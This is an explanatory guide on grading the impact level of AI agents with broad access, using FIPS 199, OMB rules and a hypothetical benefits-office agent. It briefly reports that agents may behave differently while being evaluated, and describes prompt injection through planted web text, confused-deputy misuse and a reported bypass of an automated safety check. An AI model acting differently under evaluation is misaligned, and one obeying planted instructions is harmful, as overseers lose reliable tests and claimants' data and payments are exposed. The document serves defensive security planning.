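# Categorizing the impact level of AI agents with broad access

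## What an impact level is and why agents are hard to place in one

An impact level is a grade, usually low, moderate or high, for how much harm a system could cause if it failed or if someone misused it. Organizations assign the grade before they put a system into service because it determines which security controls the system must have, who reviews it, and which official must approve it. A hospital's prescription database, for example, needs safeguards that would not be worth their cost on a cafeteria menu site.

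In 2002 the US Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, to write a scheme for categorizing federal information systems, and then minimum security requirements for each category. NIST published the scheme first, in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which practitioners call FIPS 199. A system's potential impact is low if a security failure would have a limited effect on the organization or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The security requirements depend on the category, so a system placed in the wrong category gets the wrong safeguards.

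Federal rules for AI work in a similar way. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies are run, set the current rules in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies must follow a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI that could have significant effects. If an agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the AI.

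An AI agent, a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, is hard to place in any such scheme. The harm it could do depends on its model, the data and software it can access, and the job its owners give it, so the same agent can belong at different impact levels in two offices.

### Impact and likelihood

Impact is the size of the harm if something goes wrong, and likelihood is the chance that it will. Risk combines the two. Suppose one system has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $10 million, while another has a 50% chance each year of a failure that costs $200,000. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but their impact levels may differ. A small office could absorb a loss of $200,000 but might not survive one of $10 million.

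NIST bases the category on potential impact alone, and agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities later, when they assess risk. A grade depends on what a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, someone improperly seeing, altering or blocking information) "could be expected" to do. The reviewer therefore assumes the loss happens, however improbable it may be, and asks what would plausibly follow. A reviewer can, for example, justify a lower grade because a breach would expose only names already in a public directory, but not because the office has never had a breach.

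At this stage, a well-defended system and a badly defended one are treated alike if they hold the same data, because likelihood is considered later. Leaving it until later makes particular sense for agents because estimates of likelihood are poor. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may behave differently while someone is evaluating them. It also warns that complex models can surprise even their developers, so nobody can easily assess the security risks in full before deployment. A thousand clean test runs are some evidence that failures are rare, but not of how bad a failure would be.

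Some safeguards reduce the likelihood of harm, while others reduce its impact. A filter that catches most malicious email makes failures rarer, but a message that gets past it can do as much damage as before. Removing an agent's ability to send email outside the organization eliminates one kind of damage. Reviewers therefore distinguish inherent impact, the possible harm before counting any safeguards, from residual impact, the possible harm that remains after counting them. Recording both lets reviewers tell later whether a low grade reflected harmless data or confidence in a filter.

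### Agents, tools, permissions and reach

People often use "model" and "agent" interchangeably, which causes problems when rating impact. In a response to NIST, the industry association CCIA (2026) compares the model to a brain without a body and the agent to a worker who uses that brain and a set of tools to do a task. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project to adapt the federal catalog of security controls to AI, also describes agent systems as making decisions autonomously and working "with limited human supervision".

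For example, a caseworker asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with a software vendor to next week and to let the vendor know. The agent's model calls the calendar software, which returns the caseworker's free hours. The model picks Tuesday at ten, calls the calendar again to move the meeting, and then calls the email system to write to the vendor. When the email system confirms that the message was sent, the agent stops. The model chose these steps as it went. If Tuesday had been full, it would have tried another day, or perhaps written to the vendor first.

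The calendar and email functions are tools, which are functions the agent can call to read data, change data, run code or send messages. A permission is what the system behind a tool allows the agent to do with it. The task above required access to one person's calendar and an email to one vendor, but the agent's account might well have access to everyone's calendar, and the agent might be able to email any address. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give nearly the same example of overly broad permissions, in which a calendar bot has access to all meeting data but needs only that of the person asking.

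An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send, directly or through other systems and agents. The meeting task used only a small part of that reach, but all of it counts toward the impact level, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions or been taken over by an attacker may not keep to the task. According to the six agencies, an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

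Reviewers most easily miss an agent's indirect reach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre told organizations to count software keys, standing grants of access and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", the extent of the damage if it goes wrong. An agent that can read a file containing a password can, in effect, reach whatever the password opens. According to DIGIT's report on the same advice, the centre considers the potential blast radius larger for agents designed to work with many systems and services.

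The six agencies also describe how an agent's reach can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In their scenario, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted identity. Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions misuses a trusted program that has many. The agencies call the minor tool low-risk, as would a reviewer who rated it by itself.

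### What the established methods rate

Three established methods can help grade such an agent. They were written for different purposes, and each assesses a different kind of thing.

Under the high-water mark rule in FIPS 199, a federal system takes the highest rating among the types of information it holds, such as medical or contract data. NIST left running programs out of the calculation "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the data alone would give a suitable worst case.

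OMB's criteria rate a use of AI, and they depend on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects, for instance on rights or safety. They apply to the AI functionality rather than the whole information system around it. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the single high-impact category replaced two earlier ones, for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI.

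Frontier thresholds apply to models. "Frontier AI" refers to the most advanced models, which have proved able to discover software vulnerabilities, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026). Laws tend to identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, while developers' own policies tend to identify them by their demonstrated capabilities.

A federal agency that has applied the OMB memorandum must still assign a FIPS 199 category. The Executive Office of the President specifies that the memorandum does not replace more general federal policies and that agencies should read it together with them.

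In hiring, an AI system's impact level can depend on whether the unit being rated is the information or the use. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, has advised that AI which helps evaluate applicants, or checks quality before a job offer, probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The applicants' files are just as sensitive whether the software helps a recruiter or replaces one. A method that rates information would therefore give both arrangements the same level, while one that rates uses may well give them different ones.

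NIST has plans for guidance that starts from the agent itself, but little of it exists yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the new name of its project on AI controls, lists single agents and groups of agents among the cases it will cover. By October 2026 NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI. (The name follows a September 2026 executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" for "AI", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some still use the older term.)

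### A benefits-office agent

Consider a hypothetical agent in a federal benefits office. It runs on a commercial frontier model, and caseworkers use it to get through their files. It can read:

- public web pages
- the records of 200,000 claimants
- staff email and calendars
- contracts with vendors

It can also send email inside and outside the agency, write case notes, and change the status of a claimant's payments. Staff must approve payment changes over $5,000. The agent does everything else on its own.

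Each of these permissions is normal for a caseworker, which is presumably why an office would grant them, but together they make it possible to steal records. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence on a web page telling any AI system that reads it to email claimant records to a certain address. This is called prompt injection, where an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Web access exposes the agent to the sentence, access to records lets it retrieve them, and outside email lets it send them to the attacker. If the office removed any one of these three permissions, this particular attack would fail.

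The approval rule also protects less than it appears to, because it limits the size of each unapproved change but not the number of changes. Wrong changes of $1,000 each to 2,000 claimants' records (1% of the total) would add up to $2 million, and none would need staff approval. Even one $1,000 error may seriously harm a claimant whose rent depends on the payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would advise against this agent because they recommend that organizations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But they also observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work, so someone still has to assign an impact level to agents that exceed these limits.

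The office could have started with a much more limited agent that ran on an older model, read public web pages and staff calendars, and drafted notes. Expanding this hypothetical agent one step at a time shows which changes each established method detects.

| Step | Rating of the information | Rating of the use | Rating of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the claimant records | May rise | Same | Same |
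| Let the agent change payment status | Same | May rise | Same |
| Switch to a frontier model | Same | Same | May rise |
| Allow email to outside addresses | Same | Same | Same |

The last row is troubling because outside email completes the path for the attack on the claimant records, even though it adds no new type of information and the model and the agent's work stay the same. The high-water mark method can still give this agent a suitable grade. If the office did its job, the records already had a high confidentiality rating, which covers any leak by any route. But the method doesn't show that the email permission made things worse, or that withdrawing it would help.

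The office therefore starts grading the agent by listing everything the agent can read, change and send, including through other systems. Each method uses this list. The data sources show the types of information, the actions show what the office uses the agent for, and the connection to the vendor identifies the model.

Next the office applies each method separately and chooses one level, which takes judgment because the results use different scales. FIPS 199 has three grades, OMB's test gives a yes or a no, and a frontier threshold mostly creates duties for the company that built the model. The office then checks whether the chosen level would have led to adequate safeguards in incidents and experiments where comparable agents went wrong. Finally, it revisits the level whenever the agent's model, permissions or work changes. The organization in the procurement scenario checked its agent's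 permissions only once, at deployment.

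## Listing what the agent can read, change and send

The benefits office's inventory has to be complete. If it leaves out the email tool, for instance, the office will probably rate the agent as though it couldn't send email.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends recording each agent's accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. An impact rating also requires the office to note, for each action, the credential the agent uses (a password, software key or standing grant of access), whose permissions come with that credential, whether the action reads, writes or sends, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

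The inventory should have a row for each action rather than each product. As OpenAI points out, approving access to a familiar service is different from approving everything the service can do. Searching support tickets, for instance, carries different risks from administering the ticket system. Suppose the office's first draft looks like this:

| Action | Credential | Permissions that come with it | Type | Can anyone undo it? |
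|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a web page | None | Those of any member of the public | Reads and sends | No |
| Search claimant records | Service account key | All 200,000 records | Reads | Not once data has leaked |
| Write a case note | Same key | All 200,000 records | Writes | Yes, if the system keeps old versions |
| Change payment status | Same key | All claimants, with staff approval over $5,000 | Writes | Only partly |
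| Read staff email and calendars | Grant from the email administrator | Those of every member of staff | Reads | Not once data has leaked |
| Send email | The agent's own mailbox | Any address, in the agency's name | Sends | No |
| Read vendor contracts | A contracts manager's login | Everything that manager can do | Reads | Not once data has leaked |

Opening a web page counts as sending because the agent transmits the address it wants, and an address can contain other information.

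The permissions column often shows that the agent has more access than expected. A caseworker may be responsible for only 300 claimants, but the agent searches with an account that can open all 200,000 records, so a caseworker who asks it for a stranger's file may well get it. The contracts tool only reads contracts, but the manager's login can also amend them. The office must either add "amend contracts" to the inventory or switch to a read-only account, and in this case it switches.

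Reading data doesn't change it but can expose it, and OpenAI notes that a disclosure can't always be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood can wait until the risk assessment, but reversibility matters here because it affects the size of the harm. Staff can restore an overwritten case note in minutes. If the agent stops a payment by mistake, they can restart it, but perhaps only after the claimant's rent was due.

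OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The approval rule for payments doesn't limit the number of changes, so the agent could stop every payment of $5,000 or less, potentially to all 200,000 claimants. A limit of 50 unapproved changes a day would reduce the maximum to $250,000 a day.

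### Following the indirect routes

The table lists only what the agent touches directly. To find what it can reach indirectly, the office can map its access as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an arrow from one point to another means the first has permission to access or influence the second. A user has an arrow to her own calendar but not to a colleague's, and the agent has its own arrows. *SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, describes methods that define the scope of an action's impact as every resource the actor can reach in such a graph.

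The office can do this on paper by marking everything the agent can access or influence, then everything those things can access or influence, and so on until there is nothing new to mark.

The first round marks the entries in the table. The second adds whatever the agent can reach or influence through them. Staff mailboxes receive password-reset links for other systems, so an agent that reads the mail might be able to get into those systems. Suppose the agency's fraud unit also has an agent, which reads new case notes every night and can put a hold on a claimant's payments. The second round adds that agent, and the third adds the holds. Staff must approve any payment change over $5,000 that the benefits agent makes, but a false case note could lead the fraud agent to freeze a payment of any size.

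Nobody connected these two agents on purpose, but *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) counts two agents as meeting if one can write to something the other can read, even if they cannot message each other. An agent's memory can similarly connect earlier tasks to later ones. If the benefits agent saves notes for later tasks, a misleading sentence from a web page it read on Monday could affect a payment on Thursday, when it isn't using the web. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats both memory and groups of agents as places where an attack can persist and spread.

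Some tools can call further tools, which makes it hard to reduce an agent's reach by removing tools one at a time. In *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), an agent sorted its own tools by ten kinds of effect, such as using the network or contacting a person. Its 43 starting tools already covered all ten kinds, so the additional tools it could search for added only convenience. Removing the command shell, which runs whatever commands the agent writes, eliminated just one kind of effect, because other tools could produce the remaining nine. Blocking the named network tools did not keep the agent off the network while it still had the shell. Blocking a tool that starts a second agent with the same tools also made no difference. The exact counts are open to dispute because the agent did the sorting itself, from the tools' own descriptions. The benefits agent has no shell, and if the office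 added one, it would have to redo most of the inventory.

An organization with dozens of agents will probably want software to trace these routes. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a way to analyze an agent's code and list its parts and the possible paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool.

The office also needs to find out who can put text in front of the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping one graph of who gives authority to whom and another of where information comes from and where it can go. Tools appear in both, since the agent needs permission to call a tool and then reads whatever the tool returns. The web is the obvious source of outsiders' text, but cutting it off would leave three others: anyone can email a member of staff, vendors help to draft their contracts, and claimants supply much of what is in their own records.

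These graphs show what could happen. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* describes its meetings as a measure of configuration risk, not as evidence that any data has passed between the agents. Showing what could happen suits an impact rating, which assumes that the failure happens. It is hard to know where to stop tracing the graph, because email reaches people, who can do almost anything.

A sensible stopping point is where someone makes an independent decision using their own evidence. A manager who checks a proposed payment against the original application makes such a decision, but one who reads only the agent's summary probably doesn't. The office should mark these points on the graph but keep what comes after them, because it still counts toward the inherent impact.

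### Where to draw the system boundary

A rating covers everything inside the system boundary, the line an organization draws around the things it rates together. The benefits office's agent can open every claimant's record and stop thousands of payments. If the office drew the boundary around only the agent's software (its instructions, logs and connection to the model), the agent might still be rated low impact, because that software stores little and the claimant database already has its own rating.

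The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners define an agent system more broadly, counting the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of it. They warn that tools may operate outside the area the organization monitors, and that analyzing components one at a time is insufficient because risks often arise from interactions between them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each component may be secure while the combination is not, and proving that secure components stay secure together is still an open problem. Separating networks may not help much either. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an agent that communicates with several tool servers can end up bridging the boundaries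 between networks.

OpenAI instead advises starting with separate components because they are easier to analyze than a broad system. The office can do both by examining the claimant database, the email system and the payment tool separately, then rating them together with the agent.

A boundary can also be too wide. If it included every system that exchanges email with the agent, it would contain the whole agency, and the rating wouldn't help anyone decide which systems need attention. A workable rule is to include everything the agent can read, change or send with its own credentials, and to list other systems as connections, noting what the agent could cause them to do. Under this rule, the claimant records, payment function and mailboxes are inside the boundary, and the fraud agent is listed as a connection with the note "can freeze payments of any size".

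The model's provider also belongs on the list of connections. OpenAI explains that even when an agent's software runs on an organization's own machines, it may send prompts, retrieved material and tool results to a model hosted elsewhere. So when the benefits agent opens a claimant's file, some of the file may go to the provider.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters a command into a web form and the database behind the form carries it out. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by having the database treat everything from the form as data. Language models have no such separation,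 because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far. A job applicant could therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it, and the system might comply. David C thinks developers may never fully prevent this and should design systems to limit the damage.

Trusted programs were open to this kind of misuse long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory to save usage statistics, but the company also kept its billing file there. When a user named the billing file as the destination for some optional output, the compiler overwrote the file, which the user could not have done directly. The compiler had some permissions from the company and others from the user, and could not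 keep them apart. Hardy's solution was to tie each permission to a particular file, so that users could direct output only to files they already had the right to change.

An agent can be confused in the same way even without hidden text. In one scenario from the joint guidance, an insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to. Similarly, the caseworker with 300 claimants could use the benefits agent to look up the other 199,700 claimants.

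David C equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. When rating the agent, the office can therefore read its inventory as a list of things a stranger might do. David C also recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the benefits agent would lose access to claimant records as soon as it opened a public web page. After reading a claimant's email, it could look up that claimant's record but nobody else's.

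### Why combinations matter more than counts

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of how much harm it could do. An agent with thirty tools for reading public statistics has no private data to leak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A single tool can provide all three, as did a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that Willison gives as an example. External communication is easy to overlook because it includes more than email. A tool that can load an image from the internet, or offer the user a link to click, can also send data out.

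*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed that 1,062 (8.7%) had at least one capability that an attacker could use in a chain of this kind. Most of these tools covered only one stage of the chain, so each might pass a review by itself, but together they covered every stage.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a related design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

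- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a record or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the organization should have another reliable way to check them. Meta took the idea partly from Willison and partly from a 2019 rule for programmers of the Chromium browser. That rule allows at most two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*).

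The benefits agent has all three of Willison's capabilities and all three of Meta's properties. If the office blocked every route by which data could leave, an attacker could not get the records out, and the agent would no longer have the lethal trifecta. But it would still break the Rule of Two, because text planted in an email could cause it to stop someone's payments.

The office could comply with Meta's rule by removing any one of the properties:

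| Property removed | What the office would have to do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cut off the web, mail from outsiders and everything claimants have written | Nearly all the casework |
| B | Withdraw the claimant records, staff email, contracts and payment system | All the casework, though the agent could still research public rules |
| C | Have staff approve every email, case note and payment change, and restrict web requests to trusted addresses | Much of the time the agent saves |

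Removing C looks like the only practical choice. Willison (2026) also considers outbound communication the easiest capability to restrict without making a system much less useful. He praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests, but planted text can still make the answers wrong.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. The benefits agent could look up the current eligibility rules online, then lose web and email access for the rest of the session before opening a claimant's file. But it might have read a planted instruction while online, so staff would still need to approve its case notes and payment changes.

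### Objections to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labeled each pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering more than data theft but objected to the label, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on which systems count as sensitive. An office that didn't count case notes as sensitive could let an agent without B write them, and the fraud agent might then freeze payments because of their contents.

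Human approval can fail to stop dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, real users of the product approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The benefits office may therefore get better decisions by asking staff to review one complete plan per case than by asking them to approve every email and note.

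Better automated defenses don't change an agent's impact level, because they reduce only the likelihood of a successful attack. They may also be improving enough to make such rules unnecessary, but this is disputed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models with the automated check switched on, and an Anthropic employee suggested that the company could have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said works 80% of the time.

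An agent can also satisfy the Rule of Two and still have a high impact. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against mistakes or excessive privileges. If the benefits agent read only text written by trusted staff, it would satisfy the rule, but it could still misread a policy change and stop payments to everyone on the list.

### What the May 2026 guidance would allow

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026 is stricter than Meta's rule. It warns against broad access and would also limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

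An agent's task alone is not enough to determine whether the agent is low-risk. In the guidance's procurement scenario, an attacker gained all of an agent's permissions through a minor tool. Scheduling a meeting is a low-risk task, but an agent that does it from an account that can also stop payments is not low-risk. To follow the guidance, the benefits office would need a separate scheduling agent with access only to calendars.

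OpenAI is more permissive and suggests expanding an agent's capabilities as evidence accumulates that the limits on it are working. The six agencies also recommend increasing access in phases, but they want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. They say designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

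The agencies advise this caution until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. If the office goes ahead with the benefits agent before then, it should record in the inventory that using the agent departs from this advice, and name the official who accepted the risk.

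## Rating the system by its most sensitive data

The benefits office now has an inventory of everything its agent can read, change and send. The federal procedure for rating a system starts from the data in that inventory. NIST published the procedure in three documents: FIPS 199 contains the definitions and the calculation, FIPS 200 sets the minimum security requirements, and Special Publication (SP) 800-60 explains how to carry out the procedure. Federal agencies must categorize all their information systems this way, except national security systems. NIST suggests that state, local and tribal governments, and private organizations that are part of the critical infrastructure, consider doing the same.

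### Three ratings for each type of information

Each type of information gets one rating for confidentiality, one for integrity and one for availability. NIST defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, and a loss of integrity as its unauthorized modification or destruction. A loss of availability is a disruption of access to the information or to the system that holds it. For each kind of loss, the reviewer picks the level that best describes what could follow:

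| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Limited | Serious | Severe or catastrophic |
| The organization's work | It performs its primary functions, but noticeably less well | It performs its primary functions, but significantly less well | It cannot perform at least one primary function |
| Damage to assets, or financial loss | Minor | Significant | Major |
| Harm to individuals | Minor | Significant, but not life-threatening | Death or serious life-threatening injury |

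A loss reaches a level if it fits any one of the lower rows. Most of the wording is relative, and NIST tells agencies to apply it in the context of their own organization and the national interest. A $1 million loss might be minor for a large department but major for a small commission.

The last row is less flexible. If the benefits office wrongly stops a payment and the claimant is evicted, the row's wording suggests a moderate rating, because nobody's life was in danger. But NIST offers these descriptions as examples, so a reviewer could still argue that making someone homeless is a severe effect.

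### From information types to one level

Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, the current edition of SP 800-60, divide the work into four steps. The reviewer:

1. lists the types of information that the system receives, stores, processes or generates
2. gives each type provisional ratings
3. adjusts those ratings to fit the organization and the way it uses the data
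4. combines them into a category for the whole system

The guide catalogs types of government information, from housing assistance to payroll, and its second volume suggests provisional ratings for them. A rating can change with circumstances. For example, contract information may need a moderate confidentiality rating while the contract is running but only a low one once the contract is complete.

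NIST has a standard notation for the result, in which SC stands for security category:

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

The impact is low, moderate or high. Confidentiality can also be "not applicable", as it is for information that is already public.

NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a large military installation. Its control system holds sensor data and routine administrative information. The managers rate confidentiality, integrity, and availability, in that order, as (n/a, high, high) for the sensor data and (low, low, low) for the administrative information. The high-water mark rule takes the highest rating in each position, so the system starts at (low, high, high). A system's confidentiality can't be rated "not applicable" because every system has passwords and settings that need at least some protection.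 The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because someone who learned how the system works could do more than limited harm, making the final category (moderate, high, high).

In Stine and colleagues' version of this example, the energy data in the control system of a military power supply has a provisional rating of low for everything. The reviewer raises integrity and availability to high, because false data could lead to wrong control actions and a loss of the system could cost lives. Copying the provisional ratings would have left the system rated low.

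The last calculation reduces the three ratings to one. A low-impact system has three low ratings, a moderate-impact system has at least one moderate and no high, and a high-impact system has at least one high. With low < moderate < high, and C, I and A standing for the ratings of information types 1 to n, the whole procedure is:

- system confidentiality = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)
- system integrity = max(I₁, …, Iₙ)
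- system availability = max(A₁, …, Aₙ)
- overall level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Stine and colleagues justify the final maximum by noting that the three objectives depend on one another. For instance, an intruder who breaches confidentiality by reading a password can then use it to alter records.

### The benefits agent's category

Suppose the benefits office works through the first three steps and arrives at these ratings:

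| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | n/a | Low | Low |
| Claimant records | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Staff email and calendars | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Payment status | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Vendor contracts | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| **System (highest in each column)** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

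The agent is a moderate-impact system. The claimant records get a moderate rating for confidentiality because Stine and colleagues say personal information should generally fall in that range. Their availability rating is low because caseworkers could manage without them for a day or two. Payment status gets a moderate availability rating because a claimant who needs money this week can't wait for the system to come back.

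The impact level determines the starting set of security controls. NIST's SP 800-53B provides one security baseline for each level and a privacy baseline that applies at every level (Ross and Pillitteri, abstract). According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, the low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370, counting both basic controls and the enhancements that strengthen them. The privacy baseline has 96. NIST (2025) did not change the baselines when it last updated the wider catalog.

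Most of the increase comes between low and moderate, where the number of controls nearly doubles. Access controls, which matter a great deal for an agent with broad permissions, increase even more sharply, from 11 in the low baseline to 39 in the moderate one and 46 in the high one. If the office wrongly rated its agent low, it would start without most of the access controls it needs.

But an agent can easily reach moderate. One that could only read vendor contracts would have the category (moderate, moderate, low) and the same overall level as the benefits agent. The benefits agent would also stay at moderate overall if the office took away its power to change payments. Its availability rating would drop to low, since payment status is the only information type rated moderate for availability, but the other two ratings would not change.

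This is likely to be common in government. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft for a revision of SP 800-60, quotes the federal program for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The program calls for at least moderate confidentiality, so almost any agent that reads such information will start at moderate, whether or not it can act on what it reads.

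### Whether data ratings can stand in for actions

The calculation leaves out the agent's actions because NIST assumed that the data ratings would cover the worst case. NIST states this assumption in footnote 5 of FIPS 199, where it concedes that running programs also need protection and that agencies could rate them separately.

The assumption is reasonable for a records database, because the worst its software can do is expose the records, corrupt them or make them unavailable, and the records' ratings cover all three. An agent does more than manage records, so the office has to check whether each action in its inventory has an information type that covers the action's worst effect.

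The integrity rating for payment status covers false changes to payments. The data ratings also cover writing case notes if the office counts the notes as part of the claimant records, but they don't cover sending email. If the agent wrongly emails 5,000 claimants that their benefits have ended, it has disclosed nothing and altered no record, but some of those people may borrow money at high interest or move out of their homes.

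The office can fix this by adding "messages to claimants" to the table as an information type, since Stine and colleagues count information that a system generates as well as information that it stores. They also discuss tampering with web pages and email that reach the public. They usually consider the impact low, because the agency can correct the damage fairly quickly, but they would rate integrity at least moderate where the damage to the agency's mission or to public confidence could be serious. A rating of (low, moderate, low) seems right for the office's messages, and it leaves the agent's category unchanged.

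The power plant example shows that the method can work for a system that takes actions. On their worksheet, Stine and colleagues describe the energy information as including control over power distribution, and they mention that the system can operate switches remotely. The integrity rating was high because the reviewer considered what the system would do with false data. According to NIST, the managers raised the confidentiality rating partly because of the system's "processing functions", which footnote 5 would have allowed them to ignore.

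The assumption can therefore hold for an agent, but only if the reviewer links every action to some type of information. A reviewer who lists only the databases will miss the actions that don't involve them. NIST describes its risk management framework, which includes categorization as one step, as technology neutral and suitable for any type of information system without modification. That is probably true of the framework as a whole, but the simplification in footnote 5 is harder to defend for agents because it dates from 2004, when the typical federal system stored records for people to act on.

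Even with the extra row, the individual ratings can mislead anyone who uses them to decide where to put safeguards. Web pages have the lowest ratings in the table, but they are the easiest place for an attacker to plant instructions for the agent. An office that protected each source according to its rating alone would give web pages the least protection. This problem does not affect the overall category, because the resulting harm falls on records and payments, which have higher ratings of their own.

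### Whether an authorized mistake is a loss of integrity

Suppose the agent misreads a change in the eligibility rules and stops payments to people who still qualify. On a literal reading of FIPS 199, this is not a loss of integrity, because a loss of integrity requires an unauthorized modification and the office had given the agent permission to change payment status.

The statute from which NIST takes its terms defines integrity more broadly, as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and stopping an eligible claimant's payment is improper. The change was arguably unauthorized too. The office authorized the agent to apply the eligibility rules, and the agent's password for the payment system only roughly reflects that authorization. Similarly, a bank that gives a clerk a valid login has not authorized the clerk to move a customer's savings into the wrong account.

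The draft revision of SP 800-60 provides some support for the narrower reading. In it, NIST acknowledges that people can suffer privacy harms unrelated to a security incident, but limits the guide to harms that follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some of the harm caused by an agent that logs in correctly but makes wrong decisions would presumably fall outside the guide.

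NIST considers a wider range of harms when it discusses incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. But it concerns how organizations respond to incidents and doesn't change the definitions in FIPS 199. An agency could therefore leave an agent's mistakes out of the rating and later treat one as an incident.

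For payment status, the choice of reading hardly affects the rating. The reviewer has to imagine the worst unauthorized change anyway, and an attacker who controlled the agent could stop the same payments that the agent might stop by mistake, causing claimants the same harm.

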